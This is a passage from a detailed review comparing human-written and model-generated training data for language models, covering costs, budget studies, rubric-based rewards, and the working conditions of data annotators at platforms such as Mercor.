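Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B also scored higher as students when trained with human instructions, though in those runs the datasets differed in size and teacher as well. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which scored 6.49 with human instructions and 6.85 with Magpie's. It still did better with human instructions on the first part of each question (7.50 compared with 7.16), but much worse on the follow-up (5.39 compared with 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie dataset contains multi-turn conversations and theirs doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation,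 because the other three students had the same single-turn data and did better on follow-ups with it than with Magpie. Perhaps they had already learned to handle follow-ups in pretraining and OLMo 2 hadn't. LIMA's model needed only 30 dialogues to fix the same weakness, so Ma and colleagues might have closed the gap by adding a few.

### Translated requests and Japanese culture

Because few languages have a million recorded chatbot conversations, Ma and colleagues machine-translated their English instructions into Japanese and had the same two teacher models answer in Japanese. When trained on Gemma's answers, four of the five student models scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than the chat versions released by their developers. All five scored far higher than when trained on an existing dataset generated entirely by GPT-4, although that dataset was older and much smaller.

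On the Japanese test, Gemma 2 27B was a better teacher than the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Its students scored 0.6 to 1.35 points higher than Llama's, although Gemma itself scored only 0.32 points higher than Llama. A teacher's own score is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful its answers will be for training, at least outside English.

Fine-tuning on this data improved the models' performance on writing, role play and science questions. It helped much less in the humanities category, which covers subjects such as Japanese history and social manners, but continued pretraining on Japanese text improved results there. Ma and colleagues conclude that instruction data can teach a model to follow requests in a new language but not the knowledge that goes with it, much as PLLuM's developers found for Polish. The use of translated requests may also have contributed. English-speaking users seldom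 ask how to word a Japanese New Year's card, for example, so the data gave the student models little practice with such questions.

### Human documents as raw material

Newer pipelines often have a model write both the instruction and the response but base them on something a person wrote. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, argue that a real request comes from a particular user, with their own knowledge and reason for asking. Their pipeline gives a model a web document and has it describe a hypothetical user and motive before it writes the instruction. Given an abstract about thyroid samples, for example, the model described a medical researcher who wants to design a better diagnostic test. The resulting dataset, SynthQuestions, has a million instructions.

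Zhu and colleagues tested whether this grounding helps by also having a model write instructions from examples alone, much as Self-Instruct does. Llama 3 8B scored 15.63 on AlpacaEval after training on 100,000 grounded examples, and at most 10.85 after training on the same number of ungrounded ones. On school mathematics, the scores were 58.30 and at most 45.26. Some of the mathematics gain came from documents about mathematics and code, since the grounded score was 50.34 without them.

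The pipeline still depends on people's requests, because its prompts include examples from 29,000 demanding instructions that Zhu and colleagues selected from seven "human-labeled" datasets. However, Ma and colleagues list the instructions in one of these datasets, UltraChat, as written by GPT-3.5. A widely circulated synthetic dataset can easily end up in a collection of human data.

Models can also use documents to write the responses. Peng and colleagues built 237,000 examples in law, history, psychology and other humanities and social sciences. A model picks suitable web documents using 12 criteria written by experts, cleans them up, and writes an instruction that each one would answer. It then answers the instruction without seeing the document, and the pipeline keeps the example only if this answer covers the document's core content. Finally, the model answers again with the document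 in view.

Qwen3 8B averaged 57.84 across 16 tests when trained on answers written with the document in view, compared with 55.22 when trained on answers that the model wrote from the instruction alone. Instruction-following improved most, from 38.67 to 47.70. When the documents themselves were used as answers, they scored lowest on the experts' criteria. A model trained on them also remained much less certain about the next token than one trained on model-written answers, which fits what Ren and colleagues say about familiarity. These results are a reason for caution about Baichuan's back-translation, which used published texts as responses.

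FANNO found the reverse. Answers that the teacher wrote without a document worked better, particularly on questions about common misconceptions. The two pipelines used different kinds of documents, and Peng and colleagues filtered and cleaned theirs far more carefully. A random web page may well mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

*FineInstructions* (2026) keeps more human text than either. Its developers turned real users' queries into about 18 million templates with gaps, such as "Compare and contrast" followed by two gaps. Their pipeline matches each document with suitable templates, fills the gaps from the document, and draws the answer from it too, with at least 80% of every answer required to be a direct excerpt. This produced over a billion examples, and no single template accounts for more than 0.09% of them. According to the developers' fitted curve, twice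 as many documents use only about 18% more templates.

The developers used the FineInstructions data for pretraining, so the results don't directly test fine-tuning. Models with 1.8 billion parameters scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of knowledge tests, compared with 24.0% after ordinary pretraining on the same documents and 27.1% after training on another synthetic question-and-answer version of them. On a smaller collection of documents, FineInstructions reached 31.7%, compared with 19.8% for an older method whose question-writing model was trained on academic datasets. The format probably helped, since a model trained only on questions and answers has an advantage on a test made of questions. But the other synthetic methods used the same format, which suggests that the templates from real users' queries also helped.

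### Lost variety and inherited mistakes

The best evidence on how long synthetic examples keep helping comes from a simpler kind of task. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write labelled texts in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and English, for tasks such as sorting by topic and recognising what a user wants. They gave the model ten human examples each time. They then fine-tuned a small multilingual model on either synthetic or human-labelled texts, with 20 runs for each setting.

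Up to about 100 examples, it made little difference whether the data was human or synthetic. Beyond that, accuracy kept rising with human data but levelled off with synthetic data. At 400 examples, accuracy with human data was higher by up to 10 percentage points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in English and German. Training on human data also failed less often and depended less on the exact settings.

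Pecher and colleagues blame a lack of diversity in the synthetic texts. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they acknowledge that they did nothing to encourage diversity when generating the texts. Another possible reason is that the human examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, so they matched the test in topic, length and labelling habits, while the generator had only ten examples to go by. The tasks have a fixed set of labels, so synthetic data could stop improving results at a quite different point for instruction-following.

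Instruction datasets differ in how long adding examples keeps improving scores. With Peng and colleagues' dataset of 237,000 examples, knowledge scores stopped improving after about 23,000 examples, human-preference scores after about 46,000 and instruction-following scores after about 76,000. With SynthQuestions, AlpacaEval scores were still rising at a million examples. Peng and colleagues' dataset covers a narrower range of subjects, so a model trained on it may run out of new things to learn.

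A student model also inherits its teacher's mistakes. The two versions of Alpaca pair the same instructions with responses from different teachers, and Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both in their tests of FANNO. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it scored 41.43 with the original DaVinci003 answers and 51.02 with GPT-4's. Its scores on a general knowledge test were almost equal (46.65 and 46.96), so it seems that the student gave fewer false answers with the better teacher but didn't gain much knowledge.

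### Automatic repair

Filters such as AlpaGasus deal with bad examples by deleting them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Selection to Refinement*, had Llama 3.1 70B repair them instead. The pipeline first sorts examples by quality, difficulty and topic and leaves the good ones alone. Each weak example then goes through the following steps:

1. A smaller model answers the instruction, and the 70B model compares this answer with the recorded one to find problems, such as missing information.
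2. The 70B model rewrites the instruction.
3. The smaller model answers the new instruction, and the 70B model decides whether the new pair is better than the old one. If it isn't, the reasons go into the next attempt.
4. Once the instruction is settled, the 70B model revises the recorded response to match it.

One Alpaca example gives 50% as the probability of getting "a heads" in three coin flips. The repaired version specifies at least one head and gives the correct answer, 7/8.

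Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.33 across seven tests after training on the original 52,000 Alpaca examples and 61.02 after training on 35,000 examples from the repaired version. For Dolly, which people wrote, the average rose from 55.67 with the original to 60.39 with the repaired version. In blind comparisons of 200 examples from each dataset, three evaluators preferred the repaired version in 78.5% of cases for Alpaca and 83% for Dolly. The Llama model was already trained for chat, so part of the gain may be because the repaired data did less damage to its existing skills. This would fit the school mathematics scores, which were 44.51 with the original Alpaca and 76.95 with the repaired version.

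The last step was essential. When Hu and colleagues changed the instructions but kept the old responses, the student's score on programming problems fell from 49.39 to 15.85, presumably because many responses no longer matched the instructions. The average score was highest when repair was capped at three rounds and dropped to 57.93 with a cap of five, which Hu and colleagues attribute to over-editing.

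Repair also changes what people asked. A Databricks employee wrote "What is the legal drinking age?", and the repaired instruction specifies the United States and also asks for a comparison with other countries. The new pair is clearer, and the evaluators may well have preferred it. But people ask short, vague questions, and training only on fully specified requests gives a model no examples of how to answer them.

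## Comparisons at equal cost

Most of the experiments so far compared equal numbers of human and synthetic examples. That tests which examples are better, but a developer with a fixed budget needs to know which are better value. Suppose one human example helps a model as much as ten synthetic ones but costs a hundred times as much. A comparison of 1,000 examples of each kind would heavily favour the human ones, although the money for one human example would buy a hundred synthetic ones. The answer also depends on the size of the budget, because each further example of either kind usually helps less than the one before.

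*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this. It compares models trained on human preference data with models trained on synthetic preference data that cost the same.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues priced a human example at $1.30. A synthetic one cost $0.0102 for helpfulness (general requests to an assistant) and $0.0194 for summarising Reddit posts, so the human example cost about 127 times as much for the first task and 67 times as much for the second:

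| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The human examples came from existing datasets. For the synthetic ones, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote each request in the role of a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two candidate responses. A second model, Qwen3 32B, compared the two responses 32 times, and the one it picked more often counted as the better response.

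Nearly all the money for synthetic data went to this voting. Generating the helpfulness data cost $15.56, and judging it cost $1,052.67. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair matched the majority, so a single vote, at about $0.0005 per example, would usually have given the same label.

Three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) first went through SFT on the preferred responses. They then trained on the full pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO minimises

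−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability before DPO began, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β limits how far the model drifts. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared each model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

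Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. The win rates of Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The share of Olmo's responses that stopped mid-sentence also rose at $1,000, from 5.5% to 17.5%, so the fall may reflect a fixable fault in the generated text or the training.

Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human sources, stayed close to the untrained baseline at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues did not test human helpfulness data at budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossover could come well before $13,000.

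On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

Comparing equal numbers of examples would have reversed the result on helpfulness. For two of the three models, the 10,000 human examples, which cost $13,000, beat the 9,800 synthetic ones, which cost $100.

### Why the small human datasets did so badly

The 769 human examples made surprisingly little difference, given that LIMA turned a base model into a good assistant with 1,000. The training settings may partly explain this. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so a model received about 10 updates during SFT from $100 of human data and 96 from $1,000, but over 1,200 from $100 of synthetic helpfulness data. Extra passes have helped with small reasoning datasets and would not have raised the annotation cost here, so the results at $1,000 and below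 probably understate what the human examples could do.

In one case, training on a small human dataset made the model worse. Qwen's win rate on summarisation fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human examples. It returned to 42% with about 6,000 examples ($7,800) and reached 53% with 12,000 ($15,600). Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

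The results also depend on the judge's instructions for summaries, which make format and conciseness decisive. A summary with false starts or planning notes loses to a clean one even if it covers more of the post. Untrained models tend to ramble, which probably explains why Olmo and Llama stayed near zero until they had enough examples to learn when to stop.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons (kappa 0.58) but only 60% of the summarisation comparisons (kappa 0.21). The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring for helpfulness but means little for summarisation, where the two researchers hardly shared a standard.

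### Who wrote the "human" data

The preference data in the study came from four human sources, and models wrote most of the responses in three of them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had 17 models answer requests from real users and other sources, then paid annotators to compare the answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with its models and chose between two replies at each turn. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick the better of two summaries. The fourth source, SHP, consists of Reddit comments.

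| Dataset | Requests or posts | Responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general part | Real chatbot users | Models popular in August 2024 | 3 to 5 paid annotators per pair |
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters, from 2022 or earlier | The crowdworker in the conversation |
| TL;DR | Reddit users | Models from 2020 or earlier, plus the original reference summaries | Paid evaluators |
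| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users | Nobody directly; inferred from votes |

In the deposit case, HelpSteer3 would contain two emails written by models and several people's judgments of them. A model trained on this data learns to write like the model whose email people preferred, rather than like a person. Banerjee and colleagues were therefore comparing human choices among one set of model responses with a model's choices among another set. The two sets differed in their requests, the models that wrote the responses and the judges.

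The age of the responses could explain much of the gap. Replacing chatbot replies from 2023 with newer ones made a large difference in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. The responses in TL;DR are even older, and summarisation is the task where human data never caught up with synthetic data. HelpSteer3 has the newest responses and gave the best results among the human sources. Anthropic HH came second in the reported results, although an appendix to the study lists it as used only for evaluation.

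SHP is the only one of the four datasets in which people wrote all the responses, and models trained on it ended up below the untrained baseline. This is weak evidence about what trained annotators' answers would achieve, because the Reddit users were talking to each other rather than writing as an assistant, and they upvote jokes and early comments as well as useful answers. LIMA took three quarters of its examples from community websites and got good results, but it selected them much more strictly.

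The comparisons on the four datasets do not test demonstrations that annotators wrote for the purpose. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write high-quality assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of Anthropic's model to the writers' about 57% of the time. But Bai and colleagues used the writers' replies only for comparison, and they caution that the result may not hold for real tasks.

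### How firm the price is

The figure of $1.30 comes from a single older project. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowdworkers at least $60,000, or $1.54 per conversation, for 38,961 conversations in which the workers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Banerjee and colleagues also divided the sum by a larger count of about 45,000 and chose a price at the low end of the range.

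However, one conversation can yield several preference pairs, because the crowdworkers compared two responses at every turn. Conversations in Anthropic's related data typically contain about four comparisons. On that basis, one comparison would cost less than $0.40. A HelpSteer3 preference pair would cost more than $1.30, because three to five people each read about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses and then justified their choice in writing. Wang and colleagues also discarded pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly, which raises the cost per accepted example.

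Banerjee and colleagues redrew their curves for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, and the pattern held, but the plausible range is wider. At $0.35 per pair, the 10,000 human examples would cost $3,500. At $0.67 for each of three to five verdicts, they would cost between $20,000 and $33,500. The advantage of synthetic data on small budgets holds at either extreme, because the 769 human examples that barely helped would cost $269 even at $0.35 each. The price does change the budget at which human data becomes competitive on helpfulness.

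The prices also leave out engineering. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing together would raise the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. Synthetic pipelines need engineers too. Banerjee and colleagues had to write filters for repetitive and badly formatted text, and these removed about half of the generator's output.

### Splitting the money

A developer might hope to get the best of both by buying some of each. If a share α of the budget goes to human examples at a price c_h and the rest to synthetic ones at a price c_s, then

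human examples / synthetic examples = [α / (1 − α)] × (c_s / c_h)

With the helpfulness prices, c_s / c_h is about 1/127. A developer who spends 90% of the money on people gets 9 × 1/127, or about one human example for every 14 synthetic ones. With $13,000, that would be 9,000 human examples and 127,000 synthetic ones. Rearranging the formula gives the share of the money needed to make a share s of the examples human:

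α = s × c_h / [s × c_h + (1 − s) × c_s]

Equal numbers require 99.2% of the money. Even a dataset that is only 2.5% human requires 77%.

Banerjee and colleagues trained on mixtures of human and synthetic data that cost $13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. On almost every model and task, the mixture did worse than whichever source was better on its own. On summarisation, Llama's win rate with mixtures was 52% to 56%, below both the best human result (59%) and the best synthetic one (72%). The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes the better source.

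For helpfulness, these mixtures contained between 13% and 44% human examples. They were largely the full human dataset with cheap synthetic examples added. The experiment therefore covered the expensive end of the range, where a developer already has thousands of human examples, and the results don't show how a small number of human examples would affect a mostly synthetic dataset.

### A few human examples among many synthetic ones

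In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) took eight datasets for checking facts and answering questions about a text, had GPT-3.5 generate new examples from the same texts, and gradually replaced the human examples with these while keeping the total constant. On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it a lot. Datasets of 5,000 examples gave reliably better results with just 125 human examples than with none.

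They then estimated how many synthetic examples would be worth as much as 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the scores of models trained on synthetic data alone,

score = a₀ + a₁ × log(number of examples)

and read off how far along the curve a model would have to go to match the gain from adding the human examples. For example, suppose doubling a synthetic dataset adds one point and 200 human examples add three. Matching them takes three doublings, so a developer with 5,000 synthetic examples would need 35,000 more. Dividing the extra synthetic examples by 200 gives the price ratio below which the human examples are the better buy:

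| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples to match 200 human ones (median) | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | 185 |
| WANLI (inference between sentences) | 16,905 | 85 |
| ROPES (reasoning from a passage) | 6,006 | 30 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 237 | 1.2 |

If a human example costs 127 times as much as a synthetic one, human examples would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA. At 67 times, they would also be worth buying for WANLI. These figures are rough, because when more synthetic data barely raises the score, matching even a small gain takes a very large number of synthetic examples. The mean estimate for FairyTaleQA is 281,951 examples, over seven times the median. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally, and take them as evidence that human data may allow scores that synthetic data alone can't reach.

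Human data may have helped partly because the test questions came from the same datasets. But when Ashok and May trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another, more synthetic data still lowered the scores. WANLI counts as human data here, although GPT-3 wrote most of its text and people mainly supplied the labels. Its 200 valuable examples therefore show the worth of human judgment more than of human writing.

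These tasks have definite answers, and a few correct examples can fix some kinds of error in a dataset for them. It is not known whether 125 human-written emails would help an assistant trained on 5,000 synthetic ones as much. Banerjee and colleagues list small, targeted additions of human-written data as future work.

### Sending people the pairs that models get wrong

Mixing at random spends most of the human budget on examples that a model would have handled correctly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead directed people to the preference pairs that a model had probably mislabelled, much like the triage of labels in SANT. Their method has four steps:

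1. GPT-4o picks the better response in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on GPT-4o's choices and then scores the same pairs. The margin is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.
3. A high margin means that the choice fits the general pattern, so it stands. A strongly negative margin suggests a plain mistake, so the program reverses the choice. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between.
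4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy of GPT-4o's, and the process repeats. Each human label appears several times in the training data, so that the far more numerous model labels don't drown it out.

The final reward model labels the whole dataset, which then serves for DPO. Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic HH and TL;DR, two of the datasets in the budget study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often each trained model beat the model from before DPO:

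| Who labelled the pairs | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Having humans label selected pairs helped much more than having them label random ones. It even worked better than having them label every pair, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy human judgments.

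The top and bottom rows also help to interpret the budget study, because they differ only in who judged the responses. On TL;DR, replacing GPT-4o's labels with human ones added just one point. The large gap that Banerjee and colleagues found on summarisation therefore probably comes more from the old summaries in the human dataset than from who chose between them. Human judgment did matter on Anthropic HH, where human labels added 6.5 points.

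Plain mixtures of human and synthetic data may give disappointing results because they omit two steps that Xu and colleagues used: repeating the human labels and discarding doubtful model labels. Without these steps, five rounds of human labelling raised the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic HH only from 75.0% to 75.8%. With both, accuracy reached 87.7%. Banerjee and colleagues pooled their examples without weighting or selection.

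At the prices from the budget study, a pair labelled this way would cost about 0.06 × $1.30 + $0.0102 = $0.09, a fifteenth of the human price but nearly nine times the synthetic one. This estimate is optimistic because, as with SANT, the human labels already existed and the doubtful pairs would take real annotators longer. The accuracy figures for Anthropic HH are surprisingly high, since Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of choices. The test pairs may have been unusually clear.

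### Paying for labels or for a larger teacher

Human labels can also be more useful for training a teacher model than for training the student directly. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) compares two ways for a developer with some labelled data to spend extra money on improving T5-Small, a very small model with 60 million parameters. The developer can buy more human labels at $0.13 to $0.37 each, or pay for the computing to fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter model on the existing labels and then use it to train the small model on unlabelled text (distillation).

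| Task | Distillation: score and extra cost | Human labels: extra cost for a similar score | All available human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 74.2 for $101 | $1,032 | 76.9 for $12,899 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 80.9 for $161 | $1,980 | 87.5 for $17,443 |
| Answering questions | 17.8 for $148 | $3,321 | 26.2 for $9,981 |
| Finding named entities | 70.6 for $502 | $1,300 | 71.1 for $1,800 |
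| Writing paraphrases | 73.8 for $245 | Not reached | 69.3 for $14,469 |

Much as in the budget study, the model-based route is ahead at first, and human labels overtake it on most tasks at a much higher cost. The early lead isn't just due to the quantity of text, because when T5-Small trained on its own labels for the same 100,000 unlabelled texts, it hardly improved on any task and got worse on most.

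Buying more human labels worked better than distillation when the extra budget barely covered fine-tuning the large teacher model. Starting from 5,000 labelled examples for finding named entities, spending another $100 on labels gave a score of 68.2, compared with 65.3 for distillation. At $200, distillation scored higher, by 71.8 to 68.6. Distillation also depends on human labels, because the teacher learns the task from them. On small budgets, Kang and colleagues found it best to buy more labels and distil on less text, since a small model gains little from a poorly trained teacher.

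Today's teacher models can often do a task before anyone labels an example, which weakens the case for those first labels. In 2023, though, training the small model on GPT-3.5 labels, bought at $0.05 to $0.07 each, worked much less well than spending the same money on distillation. Kang and colleagues distilled from a model that was far smaller than GPT-3.5 but had been trained on human labels for the task.

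### Written answers or comparisons

The remaining choice is which kind of data to ask people for. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT responses and preference pairs, in over 1,000 training runs covering summarisation, helpfulness, instruction-following and school mathematics. Within each task, either people produced both kinds of data or models did, so the comparison didn't depend on the source.

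Below about 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, giving a growing share to preference pairs worked better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. This is another reason to doubt the low-budget human results of Banerjee and colleagues, whose datasets of 76 to 769 examples fall in the range where preference training helps least.

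Dropping SFT altogether also failed, especially in mathematics. Base models often gave an answer without the steps, and they were slow to learn to write the steps out because DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Using 10% of the examples for SFT before DPO solved most of the problem and raised scores on school mathematics by 15 to 20%.

These budgets are measured in examples, so Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price per example. They cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human SFT example and $0.67 for a human preference judgment, which makes the two about equally expensive. The prices can't be that close for long answers. At $20 an hour, a dollar buys three minutes of work, which is too little to write the deposit email but perhaps enough to compare two finished ones. When they made SFT examples five or ten times as expensive as preference pairs, the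 case for spending most of the money on preference pairs became stronger.

The small initial share of SFT data doesn't have to come from people either. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics solutions in these experiments for $0.0023 each. If a model's answers are sound, a developer can buy the first thousand demonstrations for a few dollars and save the budget for human annotators for judgments, or for requests that no available model answers well. For those requests, the price of synthetic examples is irrelevant, because they will repeat the same mistakes however many the developer buys.

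## Reporting and surveys on the people who do the work

AI companies hire professionals for requests that no model answers well, usually through platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. The platforms recruit the workers and sell the data they produce. Most public information about this work comes from journalists, the workers and the platforms. They can describe the tasks, pay and working conditions, but they can't show whether the data improved a model, because workers and journalists don't see the training results.

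### From short answers to rubrics

In 2022, InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers that averaged a few dozen words. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and found much longer tasks. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people wrote requests, each with an ideal response and a detailed rubric defining what made that response ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

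Other projects divide these steps among different people. In some, the worker also writes a "reasoning trace" that explains every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. In the most elaborate projects, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a company and create a hundred or more documents for it, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team then uses the documents to write requests that a model fails to complete correctly.

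Dzieza attributes the change to the older method, training on people's grades, which produced chatbots that sounded smart but were unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software can test the answer. Rubrics are an attempt to create similar tests for law, finance or advertising. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing a bar exam.

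There is still demand for general writing. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), John Horgan quotes a recruiting email inviting him to join Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output. Horgan is an established science writer, so even the generalists aren't necessarily ordinary crowdworkers.

### How a rubric trains a model

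Suppose a housing lawyer writes a rubric for the deposit email, with the points shown below. The model being trained writes four emails, and an LLM judge decides which criteria each one meets. The reward is the total divided by 10, the highest possible score:

| Email | Asks for an itemised bill (4) | Disputes losing the whole deposit (3) | Polite (2) | Under 200 words (1) | Invents a legal deadline (−5) | Reward | Difference from average |
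|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | no | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | yes | no | yes | no | no | 0.6 | 0 |

In a common form of reinforcement learning, training then makes A more likely and B and C less likely, in proportion to the last column. The next time training uses this request, the model writes four new emails and the judge scores them with the same rubric. If training uses the request ten times and samples 16 emails each time, the judge can score 160 emails with the one rubric the lawyer wrote. If the lawyer had written a demonstration instead, the model would have had only one email to imitate.

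A rubric also leaves the wording to the model. Two emails that don't share a sentence can both score 1.0, so differences between annotators' writing styles matter less.

A score carries much less information than a finished email. If all four emails get the same score, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens when a request is too easy or so hard that every attempt fails, though a demonstration may still help with the hard ones. The lawyer's rubric also doesn't penalize claiming that the tenant has photographs of the counter when there are none, so training wouldn't discourage that claim in any of the 160 emails.

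Because easy requests teach a model little, companies often want rubrics only for "stumpers", requests that their model currently fails. These become harder to find as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one. If his hours stayed the same, each rubric took at least three times as long.

### What the work pays

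Advertised rates for specialists are high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 or more. Dzieza's interviewees describe lower-paid work. One answered an advertisement for copywriters at $45 an hour, and another tagged Instagram videos for $21.

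An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are unpredictable. Dzieza met a playwright who made $10,000 a month and a worker who had applied for dozens of projects and got three. According to Fortune (2026), some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more.

As a rough estimate, if a task takes four hours at $100 an hour, review takes another hour at the same rate, and reviewers accept 80% of tasks, each accepted example costs the buyer $625 ($500 / 0.8), plus the platform's margin. That is about 480 times the $1.30 per human preference pair assumed in the budget study, though one rubric can be used to score many answers.

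The size of the workforce is uncertain. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Dzieza cites the company as saying that around 30,000 people work on its platform each week. The number hired in a year and the number working each week are unlikely to be the same in a business where projects often end abruptly. Scale AI's figure of more than 700,000 graduates probably includes everyone registered with the company, not just those working at any one time.

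The platforms also have a reason to present demand as strong. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. The statement accompanied news that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Investors evidently expect the demand to last, but they could be wrong.

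### Cancelled projects, monitoring and secrecy

The copywriter, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined a well-paid project that Mercor paused two days later and then cancelled. In November 2025, Mercor ended its Musen project, which had thousands of workers. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that the company then offered the workers places on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Workers told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same.

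Part of the instability comes from the way companies develop models. A company might find that its model is weak in chemistry and order data from chemists. The chemists' work stops while the company trains on the first batch and looks at the results. The company may then order more data, ask only for organic chemistry, or order nothing further. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project-based work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

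On some Mercor projects, software called Insightful tracks what workers do on their computers. If it classifies time as unproductive, Mercor may deduct that time from their pay. Workers usually know the customer only as "the client", and their contracts forbid them from revealing its name if they find out. They also can't describe their projects in any detail, which makes it hard to prove their experience to another employer.

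Dzieza's interviewees may not be typical, since people with complaints have more reason to talk to a reporter. But other sources describe similar problems. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. It also notes that workers value the flexibility. Both organisations campaign on these issues, so they have an interest opposite to Mercor's.

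### Do these conditions affect the data?

The most direct evidence is testimony. A retail expert told Dzieza that the target time for writing a stumper fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT for a request they couldn't answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human. Her account shows that time pressure can change what a company receives, but not how often it does.

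Another worker, Chris, switched off the software while reading instructions and worked unpaid when he went over the target time. If many people do this, the platform's records understate how long tasks take. A manager who relies on those records could decide that workers have more time than they need and lower the target again. Any cost per example calculated from the records would also be too low.

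Other links are plausible guesses. Frequent cancellations probably waste training, because people leave just as they have learned the guidelines. Someone who doesn't know which product the data is for may find it harder to write realistic requests. Low pay may drive away the best workers, but many professionals have few alternatives now, and a second reviewer may catch much of the careless work. The monitoring could improve the data if it deters people from using chatbots.

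Mercor may be able to test one of these guesses. If Musen and Nova were the same job, comparing their error rates would give some indication of how a 24% drop in pay affects accuracy. The comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of pay, because some workers left and the support channels disappeared at the same time.

### Is the human data human?

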